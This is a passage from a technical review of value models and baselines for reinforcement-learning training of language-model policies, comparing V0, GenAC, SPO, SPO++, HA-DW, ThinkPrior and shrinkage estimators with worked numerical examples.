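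The order in which a model learns patterns can depend on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a spectral version related to Muon, a newer training algorithm. In two-layer linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first and adds the others one at a time. The spectral version learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first. Neither result applies directly to V0, which uses a third algorithm, AdamW.

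Evidence that networks learn only the simple cue comes mainly from tasks in which that cue is sufficient. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, each example combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles didn't help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the experiment and finds that the strongest components of such networks do generally respond to the photographs, so even here the network may learn more than its predictions show.

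*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses "gradient starvation" to explain shortcuts in image recognition. The gradient for each example depends on the gap between prediction and outcome. Once a simple cue has closed most of that gap, little gradient is left for learning anything harder. In that work, learning smooth, large-scale patterns in an image left little gradient for learning the fine detail.

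V0 is different because the average and the query supply separate information. In the two-checkpoint example, every prediction is 0.5 before any learning, and outcomes are on average 0.2 higher than predicted on easy queries and 0.2 lower on hard ones. After the value model has learned the averages, it still underestimates easy queries by 0.2 and overestimates hard ones by 0.2, so the signal to learn about difficulty is as strong as before. Starvation requires cues that mostly agree, as the digit and the photograph did, but every checkpoint in the example is paired with both easy and hard queries.

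Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a more troubling result for cross-entropy in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They gave a linear model one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large, so the model could use it with smaller weights. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Even 50,000 passes through the training data did not bring its test accuracy above chance. It had used the shortcut for most examples and fitted the exceptions with the noise, although the perfect feature was available.

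Puli and colleagues trace this to a property of cross-entropy. When a model can classify every training example correctly, the loss keeps falling as its scores grow, and training favours the solution that needs the smallest weights to separate the classes. Here that solution used the shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that models trained with squared error also rely on shortcuts, so this property cannot be the only cause.

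The mechanism should be weaker in V0 because its labels are noisy. When a checkpoint solves a query only half the time, no rule based on general features can classify every outcome correctly, so cross-entropy has its minimum at finite scores. The risk returns if the value model can recognise individual queries, because it could then repeat the average in most cases and memorise the exceptions, much as the linear model used noise to fit its exceptions.

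Models with two kinds of input are perhaps a closer comparison, since V0 receives a context and a query. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model, training first reaches a point where the model uses only one input, then eventually moves on to a solution that uses both. The input used first is not necessarily the more useful one. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In systems that detect defects from colour images and depth measurements, one input suppressed the other even when the suppressed input worked well alone, and disturbances early in training did lasting damage. If that carried over to V0, relying on the average early in training could have permanent effects.

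How long such a phase lasts should depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks behave approximately as if they were minimising

total cost = complexity of the rule + number of examples × average loss

A simple rule has the lower total when data are scarce. A more complex and accurate rule has the lower total once its saving per example, multiplied by the number of examples, exceeds its extra complexity. To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable cue than its shape. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to shape when trained on more. The researchers varied the reliability and complexity of the cues, including in a second set-up with binary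 watermarks as a complex cue, and predicted the amount of data at which networks would switch. The correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

Applying the formula to the two-checkpoint example gives a rough estimate of how much extra complexity V0's data could justify. V0 would have between 150,000 and 590,000 training examples, with 200 to 800 from each of about 740 checkpoints. At 0.15 bits each, they would justify a rule between about 22,000 and 88,000 bits more complex than repeating the average. These figures are too high to the extent that the examples aren't independent because the same queries recur at many checkpoints. But Marty and colleagues note that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, and both V0's embedding model and TabPFN are pretrained. The extra complexity of judging a maths problem's difficulty is unknown, but an embedding model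 that already represents the problem's topic and wording should reduce it considerably.

Marty and colleagues studied rules that rely on one cue or another, while the best rule for V0 uses the average and the query together. V0 would improve by adding to the average, not by abandoning it. Most of this research therefore supports the first half of Zhang and colleagues' prediction but not the second. Their own experiments are consistent with this, since V0 trained with cross-entropy alone had a within-checkpoint AUC of 0.686, well above the shortcut's 0.5.

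### Whether balanced labels already remove the shortcut

Repeating a checkpoint's average success rate lowers a value model's training loss only if that average differs between checkpoints in the training labels. Zhang and colleagues balance those labels, but it is unclear how. They seem to apply the 1:1 ratio of solved to failed queries within each checkpoint, because the number of examples varies with the policy's ability. A very weak or very strong policy has few queries of the rarer kind to match with the others. Yet in their theoretical argument they call the balance "global" and say that success rates still vary between checkpoints. In the caption to their chart of training and test queries, they also describe a ratio that shifts as the policy improves, though this may apply only to the test queries.

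Balancing the labels within each checkpoint makes half of them successes, so the context alone gives no information about a yes-or-no label. The condition of the first theorem then fails, and the shortcut provides 0 bits.

Balancing also changes the probabilities that a model learns when trained with cross-entropy. The table shows the best predictions for the two-checkpoint example after balancing, assuming each label is the outcome of one rollout.

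| Checkpoint and query | True success rate | Best prediction on balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, easy | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Weak, hard | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Strong, easy | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Strong, hard | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Both checkpoints now look nearly equal. In log-odds, balancing raises all of the weak checkpoint's scores by 0.85 and lowers all of the strong one's by the same amount. The ranking loss cannot correct an offset that applies to a whole checkpoint, and the cross-entropy loss, which is supposed to ensure calibration, would cause the error. The strong checkpoint still scores higher on each query, so high cross-checkpoint accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

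V0 probably falls between these cases. Zhang and colleagues call their loss "soft" cross-entropy, which usually means that the target is a share, such as 3 successes in 10, rather than a yes or no. Balancing the numbers of solved and failed queries doesn't make the average share 0.5. The weak checkpoint's failures include many queries with a share near 0.1, while the strong checkpoint's successes include many near 0.9. If queries were balanced using a cutoff of 0.5, the average shares in the example would be about 0.38 and 0.56. The shortcut would then provide about 0.02 bits of information, a fifth of the original amount.

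If Zhang and colleagues balanced within each checkpoint, they had removed most of the shortcut before adding the ranking loss. Any benefit from the ranking loss would then need another explanation, such as the extra weight it gives to differences between queries.

### Fixing the average in advance

Researchers in two other fields have used a different method on a similar problem. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about pictures, but it can often guess from the question alone, since most bananas are yellow. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and a word such as "not" in the second sentence can reveal the answer. One remedy is to train a small prior-only model on just the question or the second sentence, freeze it, and add its log-probabilities to the main model's scores during training. The main model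 can then lower the loss only by learning what the prior-only model missed.

For a generalist value model, the prior-only model is simply the checkpoint success rate:

s(x, C) = log( μ(C) / (1 − μ(C)) ) + g(x, C)

The first term is a fixed offset, and training adjusts only the remainder g. In the example, the offset is −0.85 for the weak checkpoint and +0.85 for the strong one. For the weak checkpoint, the remainder must be +0.85 on easy queries and −1.35 on hard ones. For the strong checkpoint, it must be +1.35 and −0.85. Training starts at a loss of 0.88 bits, which already includes the 0.12-bit reduction from the average, so the remaining 0.15-bit reduction must come from the query. Each checkpoint's prediction errors also average to zero at the start, so the initial gradient for a checkpoint-wide shift is zero.

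In question answering and language inference, researchers usually drop the prior-only model after training because they want the main model to work when the usual answers change. With a value model, they should keep it, because the weak checkpoint's low average is real. Removing the prior-only model would raise the prediction on hard queries from 0.1 to 0.21. Training a value model on balanced labels produces the same distorted predictions. If those labels come from single rollouts, adding the offset to the model's scores gives the correct rates.

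Unlike the ranking loss, this method needs only cross-entropy and constrains the overall level of a checkpoint's predictions. Its weakness is that it requires an estimate of μ(C). Random error in that estimate does limited damage. If 256 recorded outcomes gave the weak checkpoint a success rate of 0.36, two standard errors too high, the correct remainder would still give predictions of 0.57 and 0.13 instead of 0.5 and 0.1. Selection effects are more serious. When filtering gives a weak and a strong checkpoint the same average, as in the earlier example of discarded groups, the offset doesn't indicate which is better.

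The offset also shares a limitation with the ranking loss, because what remains to be learned can be almost entirely general query difficulty. Adding the query success rate to the offset would fix this, at least for queries that other policies have tried. Nothing would then remain to be learned in the two-checkpoint example, which is correct because neither checkpoint has particular strengths. With real checkpoints, the remainder would be the checkpoint-specific correction in Zhang and colleagues' ideal value model. None of the losses they compare isolates this correction.

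## The case for telling the value model the success rate

A trainer can include the checkpoint's success rate in the value model's input instead of training away the model's dependence on it. The success rate is relevant evidence because a query's true value depends on how capable the policy is. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a value model the success rate and some related hints, and found that these inputs together made its predictions more accurate. They did not test the success rate separately, so its own effect is unknown.

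### The error from ignoring the policy

A value model with no information about the policy has to give every policy the same value for the same text. Its best prediction is the average over policies, which has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the policies' true success rates. In the earlier two-checkpoint example, the weak checkpoint solves easy queries 50% of the time and the strong one 90%. The best shared prediction is 0.7, which is off by 0.2 for both and gives a mean squared error of 0.04. Used as a baseline, it would give the weak checkpoint's rollouts an average advantage of −0.2 and the strong one's +0.2.

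The complex-number problem is an extreme case. The two models' openings were nearly identical, but the right value was close to 0 for one and close to 1 for the other. Any single prediction for both has an error of at least about 0.25, and neither a larger network nor more data can lower that minimum.

Zhang and colleagues use this problem to argue for a capability context, not for stating the average. But they describe the checkpoint and query success rates as "valid components of the ground truth".

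The average alone isn't enough to predict the results on the complex-number problem, though. In V0's routing tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 43% over twelve benchmarks and one of the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 65%. Those figures rank the two models correctly, but they are far from 0 and 1. Model size is a worse guide, since another 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39% and a 32-billion-parameter model averaged only 46%.

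Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give the general argument for adding information as an inequality:

E[(R − E[R | h, z])²] ≤ E[(R − E[R | h])²]

R is the reward, h is the query plus the answer so far, z is the extra information, and E means the average. The left side is the lowest possible error with the extra information, and the right side is the lowest possible error without it, so the information can't make the best possible predictor worse. A real network may still handle a longer input badly. It may also benefit from information it could have computed from its existing input, if the new form is easier to use. A stated success rate could help V0 because the model otherwise has to extract the rate from 256 separate outcomes.

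The argument is weaker for PPO's value model, because retraining already teaches it roughly how well its one policy performs. Telling the value model the success rate should matter most when it serves many policies, or when its training falls behind changes in the policy.

### GenAC's prompt

Shan and colleagues' method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), uses a language model as its value model. An ordinary value model outputs a number in a single pass through the network, but GenAC's writes reasoning before giving a whole number from 0 to 10, which the training program divides by ten.

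GenAC's value model uses reasoning because some value functions may need more sequential steps than a network of fixed depth can perform in one pass. Shan and colleagues support this with results from complexity theory, though these apply to specially constructed problems. They trained ordinary value models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and found that the larger ones were hardly more accurate. GenAC's value model had a lower error at every size and improved as it grew.

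In the printed example, the prompt describes the policy as an 8-billion-parameter language model with an average success rate of 0.29 on the dataset, then gives the problem and the partial solution. The value model's instructions are to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's ability from what it has written, look for progress or errors, and estimate the chance that the policy will finish correctly.

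The success rate is an exponential moving average of rewards, so it lags behind when the policy improves. It also contains much less information about the policy than V0's context does, so evidence of the policy's particular strengths can come only from the partial solution.

V0 predicts the value at the start of an answer, before the policy has written anything. GenAC estimates that value from the rewards of the eight rollouts it samples per query during training, so its value model scores only partial answers, at intervals of about 120 tokens. Because that model's input always includes some of the policy's work, GenAC's results may not carry over to V0's task.

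### Training stages and reward

The value model starts as Qwen3-8B-Base and trains in three stages. In the first, it learns to imitate reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote for 12,800 partial solutions. GPT-5 is not an accurate judge of this policy, so the stage mainly helps by teaching the value model to reason at a consistent length. Skipping it raised the final error only from 0.051 to 0.056.

The second stage keeps the policy fixed and trains the value model by reinforcement learning. Each prediction v earns

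reward = 1 − (r − v)²

where r is 1 if the policy's rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed. An answer that the program can't read as a number earns nothing. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (v − p)²

which is highest when v equals p. With p at 0.3, for example, a prediction of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while 0.5 earns 0.75 and 0 earns 0.70.

In the third stage, the policy and the value model train together. PPO updates the policy using the value model's predictions, and the success rate in the prompt changes as the policy improves.

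This reward does not discourage the context shortcut. If the policy succeeds 29% of the time, a value model that always answers 3 out of 10 earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for one that always answers 5. As with V0's cross-entropy, the value model can earn more by distinguishing promising partial answers from bad ones, but GenAC has no ranking loss to encourage this.

### What the hints add

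To measure accuracy, Shan and colleagues took 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems and had the policy continue each one 16 times. They used the share of continuations that succeeded as the true value. The table gives the mean squared error with and without the hints about the policy.

| Value model | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no special training | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no special training | 0.299 | 0.308 |
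| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The hints lowered GPT-5's error by 21%. This is the clearest evidence that they carry useful information, since GPT-5 had no training on this policy's results. They made little difference to the untrained Qwen model, which did worse than always predicting 0.5, a strategy whose error can't exceed 0.25. They lowered the fully trained value model's error by 12%. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, reducing the error from 0.137 to 0.051 with the hints in place.

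These figures can't show how much the success rate contributed, because the hints also include the model's size, and Shan and colleagues count the instruction to infer the policy's ability as part of the same technique. They leave "decomposing" the prompt to future work.

The test also used a single fixed policy, so the stated size never changed and the stated success rate hardly did. A value model without the hints could learn from thousands of rewards that this policy succeeds about 29% of the time, so stating the success rate added almost no information that training couldn't supply. The improvement from 0.058 to 0.051 might come from having that information in a more convenient form or from the other instructions. It might also be due to chance, since the comparison has no error bars.

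The hints should be most useful when the policy changes, because the value model's weights may then be out of date. Shan and colleagues did not test this, which would require removing the hints during the third stage or comparing predictions across several checkpoints.

### Ranking and policy training

Shan and colleagues also tested whether the value model could pick the best of several continuations of the same partial answer. They estimated each candidate's true value from 32 completions. The table shows how often each value model gave its highest score to the best candidate.

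| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary value model | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

All the candidates for a problem come with the same stated success rate, so a value model that merely repeated it would rank them no better than chance. GenAC's value model clearly uses the text as well, and the shared rate can't directly explain why it ranks candidates better than an ordinary value model. Its advantage in accuracy was also larger on unfamiliar datasets, which is consistent with its reasoning accounting for much of that advantage.

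The results for policy training are less decisive. After 200 steps, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks. Three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. Three runs of VC-PPO, a version of PPO that trains its value model in advance, averaged 50.9%, and the best of them reached 51.2%. Shan and colleagues report only one GenAC run, so its lead of about one point over VC-PPO could be partly luck.

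Most of that lead comes from two competition benchmarks, AIME 2024 (30.0% against 26.2%) and AMC 2023 (74.5% against 71.3%). GenAC was slightly behind the VC-PPO average on three of the other four benchmarks. Shan and colleagues estimate that it also needs 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO. They did not train a policy using GenAC without its hints, so the gain is evidence for the method as a whole, not specifically for stating the success rate.

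### A test with altered success rates

The ablation also does not show whether the value model relies too heavily on the stated number, a tendency known as anchoring in research on human judgement. A direct test would keep the query and partial answer fixed and change only the success rate in the prompt, for example from 0.29 to 0.60.

The prediction should usually rise, because a stronger policy is more likely to finish the answer correctly. To find out by how much, the tester needs two real checkpoints with those success rates and has to sample many continuations of the same partial answer from each. The result is a ratio:

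sensitivity = change in the prediction / change in the true chance of success

Suppose the weaker checkpoint completes the answer correctly 40% of the time and the stronger one 55%. If the value model's prediction rises by 0.15 between the two, its sensitivity is 1, which is correct. If the prediction doesn't change, the sensitivity is 0 and the model isn't using the stated rates. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6, in line with the stated rates, the sensitivity is 2 and the model is anchoring on them.

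One partial answer would not be enough, because with 64 continuations from each checkpoint, the measured difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging both changes over 100 partial answers from different problems would reduce the standard error to about 0.009. The tester should also sample several predictions for each prompt, since GenAC's value model can produce different reasoning each time.

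Completed answers would make a useful control. Once the policy has written its final answer, its average success rate is almost irrelevant to whether that answer is right, so a prediction that changes with the stated rate is probably wrong. Changing the model size separately would show whether the value model relies on size instead.

The test should use a value model trained on prompts with a range of success rates. If every training prompt gave a rate near 0.29, the model might respond strangely to 0.60 only because it had not been trained on rates that high.

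### Other information that helps

A success rate is an example of *privileged information*, which the value model receives during training but the policy does not. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, using such information does not bias the average direction of the policy's updates if the information is independent of the next token, given the query and the answer so far. A reference answer meets this condition, as do other rollouts for the same query and their rewards, but the reward of the rollout being scored does not.

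GenAC breaks this condition slightly, because it adds a batch's rewards to the moving average before the value model scores that batch. The effect should be negligible if the average moves slowly. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong et al., 2026) tested the extreme case by giving a value model the complete rollout and its reward. The training loss fell to zero, but on new rollouts the predictions had no correlation with those of the paper's main value model. A value model that always output the reward would make every advantage zero if it were used as the baseline.

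Venkatraman and colleagues compared value models with and without extra information while training a 4-billion-parameter policy. For a mixture of reasoning puzzles, the extra information was the correct answer. For sudoku, in which the policy filled one cell per turn, it was the solved grid. For CodeIO, in which the policy predicts a program's input or output, it was three other rollouts with their rewards.

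The value model with extra information led to the highest training reward in all four experiments, which included two versions of the reasoning puzzles. The gain was largest in sudoku, perhaps because an ordinary value model has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move is good. In CodeIO, the ordinary value model did slightly worse than a group-mean baseline, and the one with other rollouts did better than both. Each result is an average of only two or three runs. Both kinds of value model used the same amount of hardware, which was more than the group-mean baseline used.

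The average reward of the other rollouts for a query is also privileged information. It estimates the current policy's success rate on that particular query, so it is more specific than the checkpoint success rate, but it is noisy. With three other rollouts and a true rate of 0.5, its standard error is 0.29. Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, combines it with an ordinary value model's prediction V:

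baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other rewards + ρ × V

TETHER uses a success rate without relying on a network to interpret it. Its weight ρ starts at 0 and adjusts according to which mixture best predicted recent rewards. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four tasks tested, though it still did worse than the group mean in sudoku.

Seeing other rollouts can help a value model more than knowing only their average reward. Manvi and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter value model up to 32 rollouts for the same query, with their rewards. Its squared error fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of an answer and from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third. The rollouts also lowered the training loss more than the correct answer did, presumably because they show both the answer and how the policy tends to work. Each doubling of the number of rollouts reduced the prediction loss by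 about 10%.

This accuracy had a large effect when Manvi and colleagues set each token's advantage to the change in predicted value that the token caused. The policy scored 29.3% on AIME 2025 with the extra rollouts and 11.5% with an ordinary value model. When they smoothed the changes over roughly the next 100 tokens, the scores were 16.6% with the extra rollouts and 17.3% with the ordinary model, so the benefit depended on how they used the predictions in training. They tested only one small model, and they kept the value model fixed while the policy trained.

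*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of different hints, which Shan and colleagues did not do. Its value model receives one successful and one failed rollout for the same query, each with its label. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training with different versions of the hints.

| Information given to the value model | 4-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
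|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| One success and one failure, labelled | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| The same rollouts without labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Two rollouts with the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| Correct final answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |

The labelled pair worked best although it reveals very little about the policy's success rate. Whenever the other rollouts include both outcomes, the pair contains one success and one failure, no matter how often the policy solves the query. Most of the benefit must therefore come from comparing the partial answer with a good attempt and a bad one. The pair also let Liang and colleagues use a much smaller value model, with 0.6 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with it reached 47.8%, still well above PPO with a full-sized value model.

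None of these experiments tested the checkpoint success rate, so they don't show that it is useless, but they suggest that information about the particular query is more useful when it is available. V0 can't use other rollouts for the query, because it makes its prediction before the policy has attempted it. During training, the checker needs a reference answer, so V0 could also receive that answer when it is used to allocate rollouts, but it would not have one when routing users' queries.

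## The case for keeping the history outside the value model

Trainers can also keep past outcomes out of the value model and turn them into a success rate with a simple formula. Each new rollout then changes the estimate by a known amount, and the trainer can trace an error back to the outcomes behind it. But past outcomes give no information about a query the policy has never tried. V0.5 tries to avoid this problem by starting from V0's prediction and correcting it with a few new rollouts.

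### A running count for each query

SPO, the method in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replaces GRPO's group of rollouts with a single rollout per query and a table of past results. For each query the table holds two numbers, α and β, which are roughly the policy's past successes and failures. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates that gets narrower as the counts grow. SPO uses the mean of this distribution as its baseline:

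v = α / (α + β)

After a rollout with reward r (1 or 0), it shrinks the old counts and adds the new outcome:

α ← ρα + r

β ← ρβ + (1 − r)

The factor ρ depends on how much the policy has changed since it last answered the query. SPO measures this change as the KL divergence D between the two versions of the policy, which is zero when they give every answer the same probability. It then sets ρ = 2^(−D/D_half), where D_half is the divergence that would halve the old counts, but keeps ρ between 0.875 and 0.96. Each visit to a query therefore removes between 4% and 12.5% of the old counts, however much the policy has changed.

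Before training starts, the policy answers every query eight times. Suppose two of the eight answers to a query are correct, so α = 2, β = 6 and the baseline is 0.25. If the first training rollout succeeds, its advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With ρ at 0.875, the counts become

α = 0.875 × 2 + 1 = 2.75

β = 0.875 × 6 + 0 = 5.25

and the new baseline is 2.75 / 8, or 0.34. A failure would have lowered it to 0.22. SPO computes the advantage before it updates the table, so a rollout never affects its own baseline and the average direction of the policy's updates stays correct.

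If the policy did not change, this running estimate would be as precise as the mean of 15 new rollouts when ρ is 0.875, or 49 when ρ is 0.96. But the policy changes during training, and SPO revisits a given query only occasionally. Suppose the policy's success rate on every query rises by 0.5 percentage points per step, and SPO revisits this query every eight steps. After 40 steps, the true success rate has risen from 0.25 to 0.45, but the table's estimate has reached only 0.29 on average.

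SPO has a second step that removes most of this error. It subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage, then divides by the standard deviation. If all the estimates are 0.16 too low, the average advantage is +0.16 and the subtraction cancels it. The effective baseline is

v + (batch's actual success rate − batch's average v)

The policy's general level comes from the current batch, so the table only needs to be accurate about the differences between queries. With this method, a trainer doesn't need a value model to track the checkpoint success rate.

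*CERO* (2026), a method for deciding how many rollouts each query gets, keeps a similar Beta distribution but gradually discounts old evidence, which moves the distribution back towards a starting guess. It prioritizes queries with a predicted success rate near one half, but less so when the estimate is uncertain.

### What SPO gains over GRPO

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, with a Python interpreter available. GRPO used 256 queries per step with eight rollouts each, and SPO used 2,048 queries with one rollout each. The table compares them on five competition benchmarks, first by the accuracy of the most common answer among 32 and then by the average accuracy of a single answer.

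| Benchmark | GRPO, majority of 32 | SPO, majority of 32 | GRPO, single answer | SPO, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | 83.3% | 84.0% | 77.6% | 74.9% |
| AIME 25 | 72.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| BeyondAIME | 45.6% | 46.9% | 39.0% | 40.3% |
| BRUMO 25 | 56.7% | 64.0% | 56.9% | 59.0% |
| HMMT 25 | 44.2% | 47.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Average | 60.4% | 63.8% | 55.7% | 56.0% |

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO) emphasises a 3.4-point gain in majority voting, but training rewards single answers, and the gain for those is only 0.3 points, reported without error bars. SPO also trained on eight times as many different queries per step, which could help regardless of the baseline.

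There is better evidence that the table is useful. It removed nearly half of the variance in the rewards, and accuracy on AIME 25 fell sharply when the researchers removed it. Skipping the eight initial rollouts made training unstable at first, and the policy never fully caught up. Between 60% and more than 80% of GRPO's rollouts were in groups with identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. SPO can learn from such outcomes, because a failure on a query with a baseline of 0.25 still has an advantage of −0.25 before normalisation.

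A trainer using SPO also doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in a group. In a simulation of long tasks, collecting 24 rollouts took 486 seconds with groups and 112 seconds without them. The faster method started 48 rollouts and kept the first 24 to finish. If slow rollouts tend to come from hard queries, keeping only the early finishers would make the policy's record look better than it should.

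### Rollouts that arrive late

Long tasks cause another problem for SPO's table. When many rollouts run at once, the policy may have gone through several updates by the time one finishes. SPO processes outcomes in the order they arrive, so an old rollout that finishes late counts as the newest evidence.

*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights each outcome by the age of the policy version that produced it, so an outcome from k updates ago gets a weight of 0.875^k. If a success from six updates ago arrives after a failure from two updates ago, SPO gives the success more weight because it arrived last, whereas SPO++ gives the success 0.45 and the failure 0.77. SPO++ also fixes each rollout's baseline when the rollout starts, so results that arrive during the rollout can't change the baseline.

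The weights can fall too quickly when training rarely returns to a query. One experiment used 1,500 maths problems and 128 rollouts per update, so each problem came up about once every 12 updates. After 12 updates, the old evidence has lost about 80% of its weight. If every update counts as a new version of the policy, the latest outcome makes up nearly four fifths of the estimate, and the baseline is little better than the result of the previous attempt.

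Ruan and colleagues compared SPO++ with SPO on these problems and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On ALFWorld, SPO++ raised the average reward over training from 0.53 to 0.72 with a 0.8-billion-parameter policy, and from 0.52 to 0.68 with a 2-billion-parameter policy. On the maths problems, it raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.24. They think the maths gain was smaller because answer length matters less there, but the rapid forgetting may have contributed.

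Most of the improvement seems to come from a different change. SPO normalises advantages as if every rollout counted equally, although long rollouts contribute more tokens to the loss. SPO++ weights rollouts by length. In a short ablation with three seeds, this correction alone added 10.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The remaining changes, including the new dating of outcomes, added 2.3 points with a standard deviation of 9.7, so they may have had no effect. Ruan and colleagues have also not yet tested the case that the new dating handles best, in which outcomes for a query arrive out of order, because their experiments never had two unfinished rollouts for the same query.

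### One running average as an anchor

Yang and colleagues use history more simply. Their method, HA-DW, keeps GRPO's group mean as the baseline and adds an "anchor", an exponential moving average of batch success rates that estimates the checkpoint success rate. The average gives new batches more weight when recent success rates have varied a lot, so the anchor moves quickly early in training and slowly once results settle.

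HA-DW uses the anchor to decide whether a query is hard or easy for the current policy, and multiplies each advantage by

λ × exp(± |group mean − anchor|)

where λ is a constant. On queries below the anchor, the sign is plus for successes and minus for failures. On queries above it, the signs are reversed. With an anchor of 0.5 and two successes in eight rollouts, each success counts 1.28 times as much and each failure 0.78 times as much, before multiplying by λ.

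The history is meant to correct a bias in groups that contain both successes and failures, where hard queries look easier than they are. This bias may not need correcting. If GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, its average update over all groups, including the uniform ones, is the correct update multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. That factor is the same for every query, so it doesn't disadvantage hard queries relative to easy ones. In their revised conclusion, Yang and colleagues limit the claim of bias to mixed groups.

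HA-DW raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter policy on five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. But when Yang and colleagues replaced the history-based anchor with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, accuracy was still between 47.8% and 48.1%. So most of the gain came from giving more weight to successes on hard queries, and the history added less than one point.

### Queries with no history

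A table of outcomes that gives every query the same starting values, α and β, produces the same estimate for every untried query, so it can't rank them. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) prove this in *ThinkPrior* for the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. With α = β = 1 and groups of eight, that chance is 7/9 for every untried query, and changing the shared starting values changes it equally for all of them.

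In the experiments, selecting problems by their history did not help early in training. The trainer drew eight problems per step from a set of 250, so it could try at most 80 of them in the first ten steps. During those steps, random selection produced uniform groups 38% of the time, while the method of Qu and colleagues, which relies on each problem's history, produced them 43% of the time.

ThinkPrior fills the gap with results from another model. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model answers each problem 16 times, and those answers together count as roughly four observations of the policy. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the problem starts with α = 1 and β = 3. Over 16 runs, this cut the number of uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with giving every problem the same start. The policy's final accuracy hardly changed, so the main benefit was saving rollouts.

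Initial estimates from another model still require answers to every query. *BASIS* (2026) needs neither these estimates nor a long history, because it samples one rollout per query and shares information across the batch. V0 needs no attempts at a new query, because it compares the query's text with the queries in the policy's record. This ability to generalise is the main argument for keeping a value model even when the trainer has a good table of past success rates.

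### Combining a prediction with new rollouts

A few rollouts give a noisy but unbiased estimate of a query's success rate. An estimate from other data may be biased, but it isn't affected by the noise in those rollouts. Combining the two, which statisticians call shrinkage, can give a better estimate than either alone.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine each query's mean reward with the mean of the whole batch. The best weight on the batch mean is

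λ = v / (v + s)

where v is the variance of a query's mean due to sampling and s is the variance of the true success rates across queries. For the weak checkpoint in the two-checkpoint example, with four rollouts per query, v is 0.0425 and s is 0.04, so λ is 0.52. The combined baseline has a mean squared error of 0.021, about half the error of the query's mean (0.0425) or the average (0.04) on its own. The batch mean is an up-to-date checkpoint success rate, so here the number behind the context shortcut is a useful part of the baseline.

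V0.5 replaces the batch mean with V0's prediction for the particular query. Zhang and colleagues use rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, so a success rate of p corresponds to an expected reward of 2p − 1. Let V be V0's prediction on this scale, m the mean reward of k rollouts, and μ the true expected reward. The baseline is

b = wm + (1 − w)V

and its error is

b − μ = w(m − μ) + (1 − w)(V − μ)

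Squaring this and averaging over possible rollouts gives

mean squared error = w²σ² + (1 − w)²Δ²

where σ² is the variance of m and Δ = V − μ is the error in V0's prediction. The cross term disappears because m is correct on average. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = Δ² / (Δ² + σ²)

If V0's prediction is perfect, w is 0 and the rollouts don't affect the baseline. As the prediction gets worse, w approaches 1.

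The trainer knows neither Δ² nor σ². A reward of 1 or −1 has a variance of at most 1, so V0.5 uses 1/k for σ². To estimate Δ², it starts with the squared gap between m and V, which contains both the prediction's error and the noise in the rollouts. It then subtracts the noise:

estimated Δ² = max(0, (m − V)² − 1/k)

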